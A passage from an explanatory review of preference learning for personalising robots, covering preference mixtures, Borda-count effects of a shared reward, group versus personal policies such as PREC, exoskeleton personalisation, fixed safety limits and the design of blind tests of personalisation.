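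Four options are too few because they leave more unknowns than measurements. Each of the two groups has three unknown differences in reward between the options, and the size of one group is also unknown, which makes seven unknowns. Four options form only six pairs, and each pair gives one percentage. Five options have nine unknowns and ten pairs. But a theorem in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) implies that some pairs of groups are impossible to tell apart from pairwise answers, however many options there are.

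These proofs let each option's reward vary independently. A robot that scores options by a weighted sum of four features can produce only some combinations of rewards, and exceptions that are rare among all combinations might be common among those. So the theorems don't strictly settle the question for such a robot. They also assume unlimited answers, which matters more in practice.

#### Why it helps to know who answered

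In the earlier example, half the people are like the commuter and half are like her father, with β = 1. When a question trades one unit of speed for one unit of gap, their pooled answers split 50–50, as would the answers of a single passenger with weights (2, 2). When one pass is a unit faster and the gaps are equal, 84 per cent of the pooled answers favour the faster pass, compared with 88 per cent for the single passenger. The car would need nearly 300 answers to this second question before the difference reached two standard errors.

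Suppose the car asks each person the trade-off question twice and records who answered. Someone with weights (2, 2) would repeat their first answer only half the time, while people like the commuter or her father would repeat theirs 79 per cent of the time. Twelve people, giving 24 answers in total, are enough for this difference to reach two standard errors.

Linked answers are much more informative because they show which opinions go together. For the same reason, a ranking, which must come from one person, is stronger evidence than the same number of separate comparisons. Zhang and colleagues note that most earlier methods for finding groups relied on several answers known to come from the same person or the same group.

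A household robot can usually identify who is answering, so there is seldom a good reason to discard that information. Myers and colleagues give two reasons for not sorting data by person. Learning each person separately wastes data, and a normally timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry. A robot can address both problems while still keeping track of names. It can share what it learns between people, and it can link only the answers from one session, during which a person's mood is less likely to change.

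### Two studies with rankings of six

Myers and colleagues' method assumes that each ranking comes from one of M groups, without knowing which:

P(ranking) = α₁ P(ranking given w₁) + α₂ P(ranking given w₂) + …

Here α₁ is the first group's share of the answers and w₁ is its weights. The robot keeps a joint posterior over all the shares and weights, and chooses the six trajectories whose ranking should give the most information about them.

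In simulation, with 100 pairs of people and 15 rankings per pair, the error in the weights fell when the robot learned two sets of weights, but not when it learned only one. When there were actually five groups, the robot predicted rankings about equally well whether it assumed five or seven, and did significantly worse only when it assumed one.

The researchers then ran two online studies. In the first, 24 people ranked videos of a simulated lunar lander. Before each ranking, the instructions told them to favour either landing softly on the pad (with probability 0.6) or staying in the air as long as possible (0.4). The algorithm was not given this instruction. The study therefore assigned the preferences, and its two "groups" were the same people following different instructions.

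The second study used people's own preferences. A Fetch robot put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf had some space but usually held cooked meals, the middle one was for fruit but was so full that something might fall, and the bottom one was roomy but held toys. Twenty-six people took part in 13 pairs. For each ranking, the system picked one member of the pair at random, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the algorithm's input did not include who had answered.

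In both studies, the robot learned from 15 ranking questions chosen by information gain and, separately, from 15 random ones. The researchers then tested how well it predicted ten further rankings. With chosen questions, the robot needed about 35 per cent fewer rankings for the lander and 10 per cent fewer for the banana to reach the accuracy it had after all 15 random questions.

That comparison is about how to choose questions. The researchers used the random rankings from both studies to test whether two rewards were better than one.

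| Task | Log-likelihood with one reward | Log-likelihood with two rewards | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, assigned goals | −8.23 | −5.91 | < 0.001 |
| Banana, own preferences | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |

So the advantage is clear only where the experimenters had created the two groups. Part of the reason may be that some of the banana pairs agreed about the shelf, so one reward suited both people.

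The single reward was also a weak baseline. It used only the top trajectory from each ranking of six, and because it had a fixed length, it could not express how consistent people were. If the scores are natural logarithms averaged over rankings, guessing uniformly among the 720 possible rankings would score −6.6. On that reading, the single reward for the lander did worse than guessing, and even the two-reward model made the correct ranking only about twice as likely as guessing would.

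The studies also did not test whether anyone needed fewer questions. Each set of 15 rankings required people to consider 90 trajectories, and no new participants joined afterwards who could have benefited from what the robot had learned. In simulation, the lander performed better with rewards learned from chosen questions than with rewards learned from random ones, but the studies with people measured only prediction.

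### What one reward for everybody represents

A manufacturer could also ignore the groups, fit a single reward to all the answers, and use it for every newcomer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this reward ranks options by their Borda count, not by the average of what people want. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

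Suppose 60 per cent of passengers are like the commuter, 40 per cent are like her father, and none of them makes mistakes. The next table adds a third pass to the two behind the lorry. It leaves the same gap as the wide pass but is slower, so everybody likes it less than the wide pass. A pass's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

| Pass (speed, gap) | Commuter's reward | Father's reward | Average reward | Borda score without the slow pass | Borda score with it |
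|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick (0.8, 0.2) | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.12 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wide (0.3, 0.9) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.28 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Slow (0.2, 0.9) | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.06 | – | 0.2 |

The wide pass has the highest average reward. But if the manufacturer asks only about the quick and wide passes, the learned reward is higher for the quick pass, because most people prefer it. Adding a slow pass that nobody would choose gives the wide pass the highest learned reward, because everyone prefers the wide pass to the slow one. The designer's choice of trajectories can therefore determine whose preference the car follows.

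People can exploit this rule as well. If the passengers who resemble the commuter pretended to prefer the slow pass to the wide one, the wide pass would score 0.4 and the slow pass 0.5, and the quick pass would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people whose answers train a shared model have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Errors in people's answers can bring the result closer to the average. With β = 1 and only the quick and wide passes, 48 per cent of answers favour the quick pass, so the learned reward favours the wide one. This happens because people like the father care more about the difference and so make fewer mistakes. As people answer more carefully, their answers show less about how strongly they feel.

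Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned reward ranks options by their average if individual differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Preferences about robots seldom meet that condition. Someone who likes speed more than average will like every fast trajectory more than average, so the differences are not independent. No algorithm can always recover the average from comparisons alone. For example, a father who would lose 1.6 by taking the quick pass and one who would lose 0.1 give the same answer if neither makes mistakes, so their answers don't show how much each would lose.

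The Borda result assumes unlimited answers, randomly chosen pairs, and a reward that can take any value for each option. The last two assumptions do not hold for a robot that selects its questions and models reward as a weighted sum of features, so its reward will match the Borda count only roughly.

#### Measuring disagreement

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of rewards for each option instead of a single number. One version gives each option a mean and a variance, and calculates r², the share of the total variation that comes from the means. A low r² suggests that something unrecorded, such as who answered, affects the choices. The researchers tested this version on language-model data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 and 0.77 for the two kinds of rating separately and 0.53 for the mixture.

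A robot could use such a model to find trajectories that people disagree about and ask a newcomer about those. But the model treats the spread for each option as independent of the others. It can show that people disagree about narrow gaps and about hard braking, but not whether the same people dislike both, so one answer from the newcomer would reveal little about the next.

### Placing a newcomer among earlier people

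Some newer methods learn a space of possible people or tasks from earlier data, then use a small amount of new information to locate a new person or task in that space.

#### A good starting point

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, train a neural reward model so that it adapts quickly. They look for the starting parameters ψ that minimise

Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

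Dᵢ is the set of comparisons from earlier task i, and L measures how badly the model predicts them. The expression in brackets is the model after one small correction based on those comparisons. The aim of training is therefore to find parameters that predict well after a correction, even if they predict poorly before it. The starting parameters act much like the population mean, and keeping the corrections small works similarly to shrinkage.

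They trained this starting point on 10 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening windows, and tested it on six new ones. It used a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task from scratch, and generally matched its results. But PEBBLE had used up to 50,000 answers on some tasks, so a twentieth can still mean 2,500, far more than the 6 to 15 in most studies with people.

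In these tests, a program gave all the answers using each task's true reward. Hejna and Sadigh also trained robots with answers from real people, but the method carried over knowledge of other tasks rather than other people's preferences. The same formula would work if each Dᵢ held one earlier person's answers about a single task. Whether it would save questions would depend on how similar people's preferences are, which these experiments did not measure.

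#### A position or a blend

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, does model differences between people. One neural network reads a set of comparisons from one person and produces a distribution over a short list of numbers, z, that describes that person. A second network takes z and a trajectory and computes the reward. Training favours values of z that predict the person's answers and penalises values far from a shared prior, which again produces a kind of shrinkage. For a new person, the robot keeps both networks fixed and only infers z.

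The method needs to know which answers came from the same person, but it doesn't need anyone to label the groups. Its tests included simulated robots and language models, and the people were simulated in both. Simulated people usually fall into a few distinct groups, so they may be easier to assign to a group than real passengers.

PAL, which Chen and colleagues published in the same year, describes each person as a blend of K prototypes. If we apply this to reward weights, with the commuter and her father as the two prototypes, a passenger who is an equal blend of them would have weights (2, 2). A single number between 0 and 1 then describes each newcomer, however many features the robot measures. In Myers and colleagues' model, by contrast, each answer comes from one group's weights or the other's.

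This method needs fewer questions, but it cannot represent everyone's preferences. For example, a passenger who dislikes speed and has weights (−1, 3) is not a blend of the two prototypes, so the robot could not learn this person's weights correctly, however many questions they answered. Adding prototypes would help, but the robot would then have to learn more about each new person. PAL's tests used preferences about text and images from real and synthetic people, so they provide no direct evidence about robots.

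#### Real drivers and a questionnaire

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 real people driving a simulated car. Each filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then drove 20 scenarios, such as merging and overtaking, with a steering wheel and pedals.

One neural network turns a driver's questionnaire answers into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a stretch of their driving. Training makes the two lists similar if they belong to the same driver and dissimilar otherwise. The car's policy then takes the questionnaire's list as an input, along with camera images and the route, so a new driver answers no comparison queries. The researchers trained the policy on 25 drivers and kept five for testing.

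To evaluate the result, they clustered all the drivers by how they had driven and counted how often the car's driving fell into the right driver's cluster. They call this an alignment score, but it is unrelated to the cosine between weights. Ten evaluators also rated how similar the car's driving was to the driver's own, from 1 to 10. The competing method in the table uses measurements of each person's driving to adjust a trade-off between speed and comfort.

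| Driver | In the training data? | Test routes in the right cluster | Same, for the rival | Similarity rating | Same, for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Yes | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| D2 | Yes | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| D3 | No | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| D4 | No | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

The car did almost as well for the two unseen drivers as for the two it had trained on, which is encouraging. But the car places each driver in a cluster once and uses that placement on every route, so the 12 routes are not 12 independent tests of the questionnaire. If there were only two clusters, random guessing would place both unseen drivers correctly one time in four. Wang and colleagues report results for six other drivers without labelling whether the car trained on them.

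The training may also exaggerate how much the drivers differ. For each driver, the method picks the other driver whose questionnaire is least similar and trains the car to behave differently for the two of them, which makes each style easier to recognise.

A more basic difficulty is that the evaluators judged whether the car drove like the driver, but nobody asked the drivers whether they would like to ride in it. Like the students in Basu and colleagues' study, the drivers might not want a car that drives the way they do.

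A questionnaire could still save comparison queries if the robot used it to set the prior. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the questionnaire predicted half the true variance in how much people care about speed. The remaining variance would be about 0.014, and the prior would be worth 45 answers instead of 23. The passenger could then correct the prior with a few comparisons, which matters most for someone with unusual preferences whose questionnaire looks typical.

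## Should a robot have one policy for everyone, one per group or one per person?

A manufacturer that has learned about its customers' preferences can give every robot the same policy, train a few policies and match each customer to one, or fit a policy to each person.

A shared policy can fail everybody when people want opposite things. Suppose a ball-tossing machine scores a throw by the squared distance between the landing point x and the basket the person wants, with a minus sign. If the near basket is at 0.5 and the distant one at 1, the rewards are

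near basket: −x² + x − 0.25

distant basket: −x² + 2x − 1

The average of the two sets of weights is −1 on x² and 1.5 on x. The best throw under those weights lands at 0.75, halfway between the baskets, and misses both.

By contrast, in the earlier tossing study, where any miss lost reward, a robot using average weights would still throw the ball into the distant basket. This would disappoint only the three people who wanted the near one.

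### Regret as the answers accumulate

A personal policy avoids this compromise, but estimating it from only a few answers introduces error. To compare the options, suppose half of all passengers like a gap of about 1 metre when their car passes a lorry, and half like about 2 metres. Within each half, preferred gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Regret is the square of the difference, in metres, between the gap the passenger wants and the gap the car leaves. After n answers, the car can estimate one passenger's preferred gap with an error variance of 1/n.

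The shared policy leaves a gap of 1.5 metres, so its average regret is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29. The group policy leaves 1 or 2 metres, whichever is closer to the gap estimated for that passenger. The personal policy leaves the estimated gap.

| Answers per person | Shared policy | Group policy | Personal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
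| 20 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

After one answer, the car puts 31 per cent of passengers in the wrong group, so it does better with one policy for everyone. Group policies do best after five answers, and personal policies overtake them soon after ten. The group policy's regret never falls below 0.04, because people within a group still differ.

This comparison favours the group policy because the car is given the two groups' preferences in advance, while the personal policy uses no information about other people. If the personal policy also started from a prior containing both groups, its regret after ten answers would be about 0.06, and it would beat the other policies in every row of the table. A designer with an accurate prior therefore needs some other reason to prefer groups, such as having fewer policies to check.

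### PREC: a few policies from good-or-bad labels

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed preference-based reward clustering (PREC), a method for learning one policy per group. Each user labels short clips of robot movement as good or bad. The designer chooses the number of policies, K, and PREC assigns users to groups.

PREC first trains a neural network, the encoder, on everyone's clips without the labels. The encoder turns the robot's state and action at each moment into 128 numbers, and it learns to do this by predicting how the state will change next. Mistaken labels therefore cannot distort it. Kim and colleagues then freeze the encoder and add K small reward networks, each of which predicts labels with

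P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−average reward over the clip))

PREC forms the groups using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning each user to the reward network that best fits their labels and retraining each network on its own users' labels. In PREC's "leaky" version, each network also learns from everyone else's labels at 5 per cent of the normal weight, so that a network with few users does not overfit. After eight rounds, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy for each reward network from recorded movements.

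The leak affects small groups most. If 2 of 30 users form a group, the other 28 contribute 1.4 users' worth of labels, or 41 per cent of the total weight. For a group of ten, outsiders contribute 9 per cent. The outside labels steady the estimate for a small minority but also pull it towards what everyone else wants. Kim and colleagues prove that the procedure steadily improves a lower bound on how well the model fits the labels, but not that it finds the best grouping.

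#### What the simulations found

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d). The 30 users were programs that each gave their own non-negative weights to three features, such as energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait, and labelled a clip good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5.

In the grouping tests, each user labelled 50 clips. The groups were evaluated with a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when users' true weights are much nearer to their own group than to the nearest other group. With five groups, PREC averaged 0.54 and the best competing method averaged 0.27, even though that method had access to the true features. With two groups, the scores were almost equal (0.64 and 0.62).

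The policy tests used 50 labels per user for Hopper and Walker2d, and 100 for the other two robots. Kim and colleagues scored the policies on three measures of welfare: the mean score across users, the mean among the worst-off 30 per cent, and the geometric mean, which drops sharply if anyone does very badly. Without label errors, PREC with three or five policies scored higher than the other methods on every robot and measure. Those methods included a single policy trained on everyone's labels, a separate policy for each user, and an adapted form of variational preference learning. The results were largely the same when the researchers added noise that altered 16 or 28 per cent of the labels.

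The next table compares PREC's results, averaged over two, three and five groups, with those of a version that had neither the pretrained encoder nor the leak.

| Robot | Mean score | Worst-off 30 per cent | Mean without encoder and leak | Worst-off without encoder and leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Ant | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Hopper | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
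| Walker2d | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

On Ant, even the mean is below the 0.5 that a clip needed to count as good, so beating the rivals did not mean satisfying the users. The leak seems to depend on the encoder: on Hopper, adding the leak alone lowered the mean from 0.68 to 0.64. (At least one published figure for the reduced version on Ant must be wrong, because its geometric mean is higher than its ordinary mean, which is impossible.)

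Kim and colleagues also varied the number of labels on Hopper. With 10 to 50 labels per user, group policies did much better overall than separate policies for each user. With 500, separate policies had the highest mean and geometric mean. The regret table shows the same crossover, but with far fewer labels. Each separate policy learned only from its own user's labels, so the test doesn't show how group policies compare with personal policies that start from a good prior.

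#### What the simulated users leave out

None of the simulated users had a negative weight on any feature, so they all treated each feature as either good or irrelevant. The tests therefore contain no conflict like the one over the two baskets. The simulated users also shared the same threshold for calling a clip good. Real people may be strict or lenient, and PREC could put two people with the same taste in different groups because one of them rarely calls anything good. Comparison queries avoid this problem, since a strict person can still say which of two clips is better.

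The researchers also assigned users to groups only if their labels had helped train the reward networks, but a company would need to know how many labels it takes to assign a new customer. Kim and colleagues plan to test PREC with real people and physical robots.

### Does every personal policy need its own validation?

Kim and colleagues want few policies partly because of regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical leg exoskeletons as Class II devices and requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. If a company had to repeat that work for every wearer's learned policy, it could not serve many wearers, but with three policies it would do the work only three times.

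Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, made a similar argument about self-driving cars and automated insulin delivery. They also measured how much people lose when the number of policies is limited and the designer already knows what everyone wants. In their simplest test, 25 users each want a character to collect something from a different tile of a five-by-five grid and return to the start. A user's reward is 100 minus the number of steps, or zero if the character skips their tile.

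A round trip past every tile takes at least 26 steps, so a single policy can score no more than 74. With 25 policies, the best possible average is 93.6. Three policies scored above 85 and ten scored above 90, so three gave more than half of the possible gain over a single policy. Sharing a policy works well in this grid because the route to one tile passes others, but two people who want different baskets cannot share a throw in the same way.

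The regulatory argument for groups is less convincing for a robot with a few adjustable settings, because a company could validate the permitted range once and let each person's settings vary within it. Kim and colleagues give no example of a regulator demanding separate validation for each wearer. However, a range becomes difficult to test as the number of settings grows. The six gait settings in LineCoSpar allowed a million combinations, and a neural policy has no short list of settings to restrict. The validation burden is therefore a stronger reason to use one policy per group when the robot learns a whole neural policy than when it adjusts step length.

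### Where bodies differ

Exoskeletons provide the best evidence for individual fitting. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) tuned a motorised ankle device for ten people during an hour of outdoor walking. Compared with normal shoes, the device let them walk 9 per cent faster and use 17 per cent less energy over the same distance. This was roughly twice the benefit of generic assistance. However, Slade and colleagues note that the generic settings were averaged from treadmill tests and might have worked better if averaged from outdoor walking.

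An earlier treadmill experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence. The individual settings averaged out to the generic ones, but people used less energy with their own, so even a good average setting left room for improvement.

Training matters even more than customisation. Poggensee and Collins, in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, trained 15 beginners over several days. Generic assistance initially reduced energy use by 10 per cent, compared with wearing the device without assistance. After training, the group whose settings the researchers kept refining used 31 per cent less energy with generic assistance and 39 per cent less with customised assistance. Customisation accounted for about a quarter of the final benefit and training for about half. Participants needed about 109 minutes of assisted walking to become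 expert, so a comparison on someone's first day may be a poor guide to which policy will suit them later.

These studies measured energy and speed, but people may not prefer the gait that saves the most energy. *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025) asked people without impairments to rate the enjoyment, comfort and naturalness of standard gaits, random gaits, and gaits predicted from their body measurements, walking speed, age and other details. The ratings barely differed. The pilot did not test gaits learned from people's own answers, so it does not show whether those would have felt better.

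A personal policy may also need feedback from each condition in which someone uses the device. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) studied nine healthy adults who used ankle or elbow exoskeletons at several walking speeds or with several loads. Each person's preferences tended to be more alike in similar conditions, so the researchers used feedback from one condition to inform the estimates for nearby ones. With five trials per condition, this raised the estimates' correlation with those based on the full data from 0.64 to 0.72 for the ankle and from 0.48 to 0.53 for the elbow. Learning each condition separately would have taken about eight trials for the ankle and six for the elbow to do as well. The analysis used existing data, so nobody tried the resulting settings.

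Learning one policy per group requires data from many people. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) learns from the wearer alone, on the grounds that collecting large amounts of preference data is impractical in rehabilitation.

A designer can also make this choice separately for each setting. An exoskeleton could use the same stumble-recovery rule for every wearer, offer a few levels of assistance, and learn each person's step length.

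### Preferences a robot should not follow

The analysis so far minimises the regret of the person whose preferences the robot learns, but the robot's behaviour also affects people who answered none of its questions. The driver who would rather hit another car than leave the road is an extreme case. A more ordinary one is a passenger who puts a large weight on speed and whose route passes a school. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), is reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The allegation does not involve learned preferences, but a car that learned from an impatient passenger could also speed there, and the children would bear much of the risk.

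One remedy is to fix safety limits for everybody and personalise within them. The robot then solves

maximise w·φ(A) over trajectories A that satisfy the limits

Suppose the car must keep a gap of at least 0.3 on the scale used for the lorry. This rules out the commuter's quick pass, which has a gap of 0.2. If the car can also choose passes between the quick and the wide one, losing 0.05 of speed for each 0.07 of gap gained, her best remaining pass has a speed of about 0.73 and a gap of 0.3. She loses about 0.11 of reward, and her father loses nothing because he already wanted the wide pass.

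The limit also guards against mistakes in learning. Even if the car learns the wrong sign for the gap weight, it still keeps a gap of 0.3. A penalty for small gaps would be less reliable, because a large enough weight on speed can outweigh any finite penalty.

Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, built a driving system along these lines. A neural network learns a person's style and chooses the speed, the following distance and when to change lanes. Simpler controllers then carry out those choices and keep the following distance within safe bounds. Schrum and colleagues justify this design on engineering grounds, saying that the network might behave unexpectedly or dangerously. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, match drivers to groups with 85.7 per cent accuracy, using fewer than ten episodes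 of following another car. They also constrain distance.

Risk to others is another reason to limit how far a robot adapts to one person's preferences. An exoskeleton wearer who chooses a less stable gait mostly risks their own fall, so the designer can allow them more freedom. But a car passenger who chooses a narrow gap to a cyclist puts the cyclist at risk. The law or a regulator should set the limits on such risks, and the passenger's answers should never change them.

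A single fixed limit will rarely be enough, since a gap between cars that is safe at 30 kilometres per hour may be dangerous at 100. A car can also stay within every limit and still be a nuisance, for example by repeatedly making other drivers brake. Designers could measure such effects as features and fix their weights, so that the passenger's answers determine only the remaining weights.

### A blind test of personalisation

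To test whether personalisation helps, researchers could let each person try three policies: the one learned for them, one learned for another participant, and the shared one. Nobody should know which is which, the order should be random, and all three should obey the same safety limits.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| People prefer their own policy to both others | Personalisation helps |
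| They prefer their own to someone else's, but like the shared one equally | People differ, but the shared policy already suits them |
| They prefer their own to the shared one, but like someone else's equally | The shared policy needs improving for everybody |
| They have no clear preference | The policies are equally good, or the study is too small |

A policy learned for one person easily beats a policy learned for someone else. In the gap example, after ten answers, a passenger's average regret is 0.10 with their own policy, 0.29 with the shared one and 0.68 with that of a randomly chosen passenger. A study that left out the shared policy would make personalisation look about three times as valuable as it is, because it would measure a reduction in regret of 0.58 instead of 0.19.

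Basu and colleagues came close to this design. Their students rated their own driving style and another participant's without knowing which was which, and nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. But each personal style copied how that student drove, and the study included no shared policy.

Schrum and colleagues' second study also tested imitation. In a high-fidelity simulator, 24 people rode in a car that imitated their own driving style and then in altered versions of that style, including a more aggressive one and a more cautious one. How much people favoured a style like their own depended on their personality, how similar they thought the car's driving was to theirs, and how fast they drove.

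*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) compared personalised driving with a baseline, and its 50 participants preferred the personalised driving on both test routes. The personalised cars may simply have driven better. Including a ride in a car personalised for someone else would have helped to rule this out. The paper also reports that the personalised policies resembled one another slightly less (similarity scores of 0.638 and 0.672 on the two routes) than they resembled the baseline (0.641 and 0.689). It presents this as evidence of individual styles, but random errors in fitting each policy could produce the same pattern.

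The gait pilot had the most similar structure, but it used a random gait instead of someone else's. Participants generally rated the last gait they tried as more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever gaits those were. A blind test therefore needs practice beforehand as well as a random order.

None of these studies compared all three policies using preferences learned from people's answers. Such a study would need more participants than most studies in this field have had. If 70 per cent of people prefer their own policy to the shared one, and each person chooses between the two once, researchers need about 47 people for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. If only 60 per cent prefer their own, researchers need about 194.
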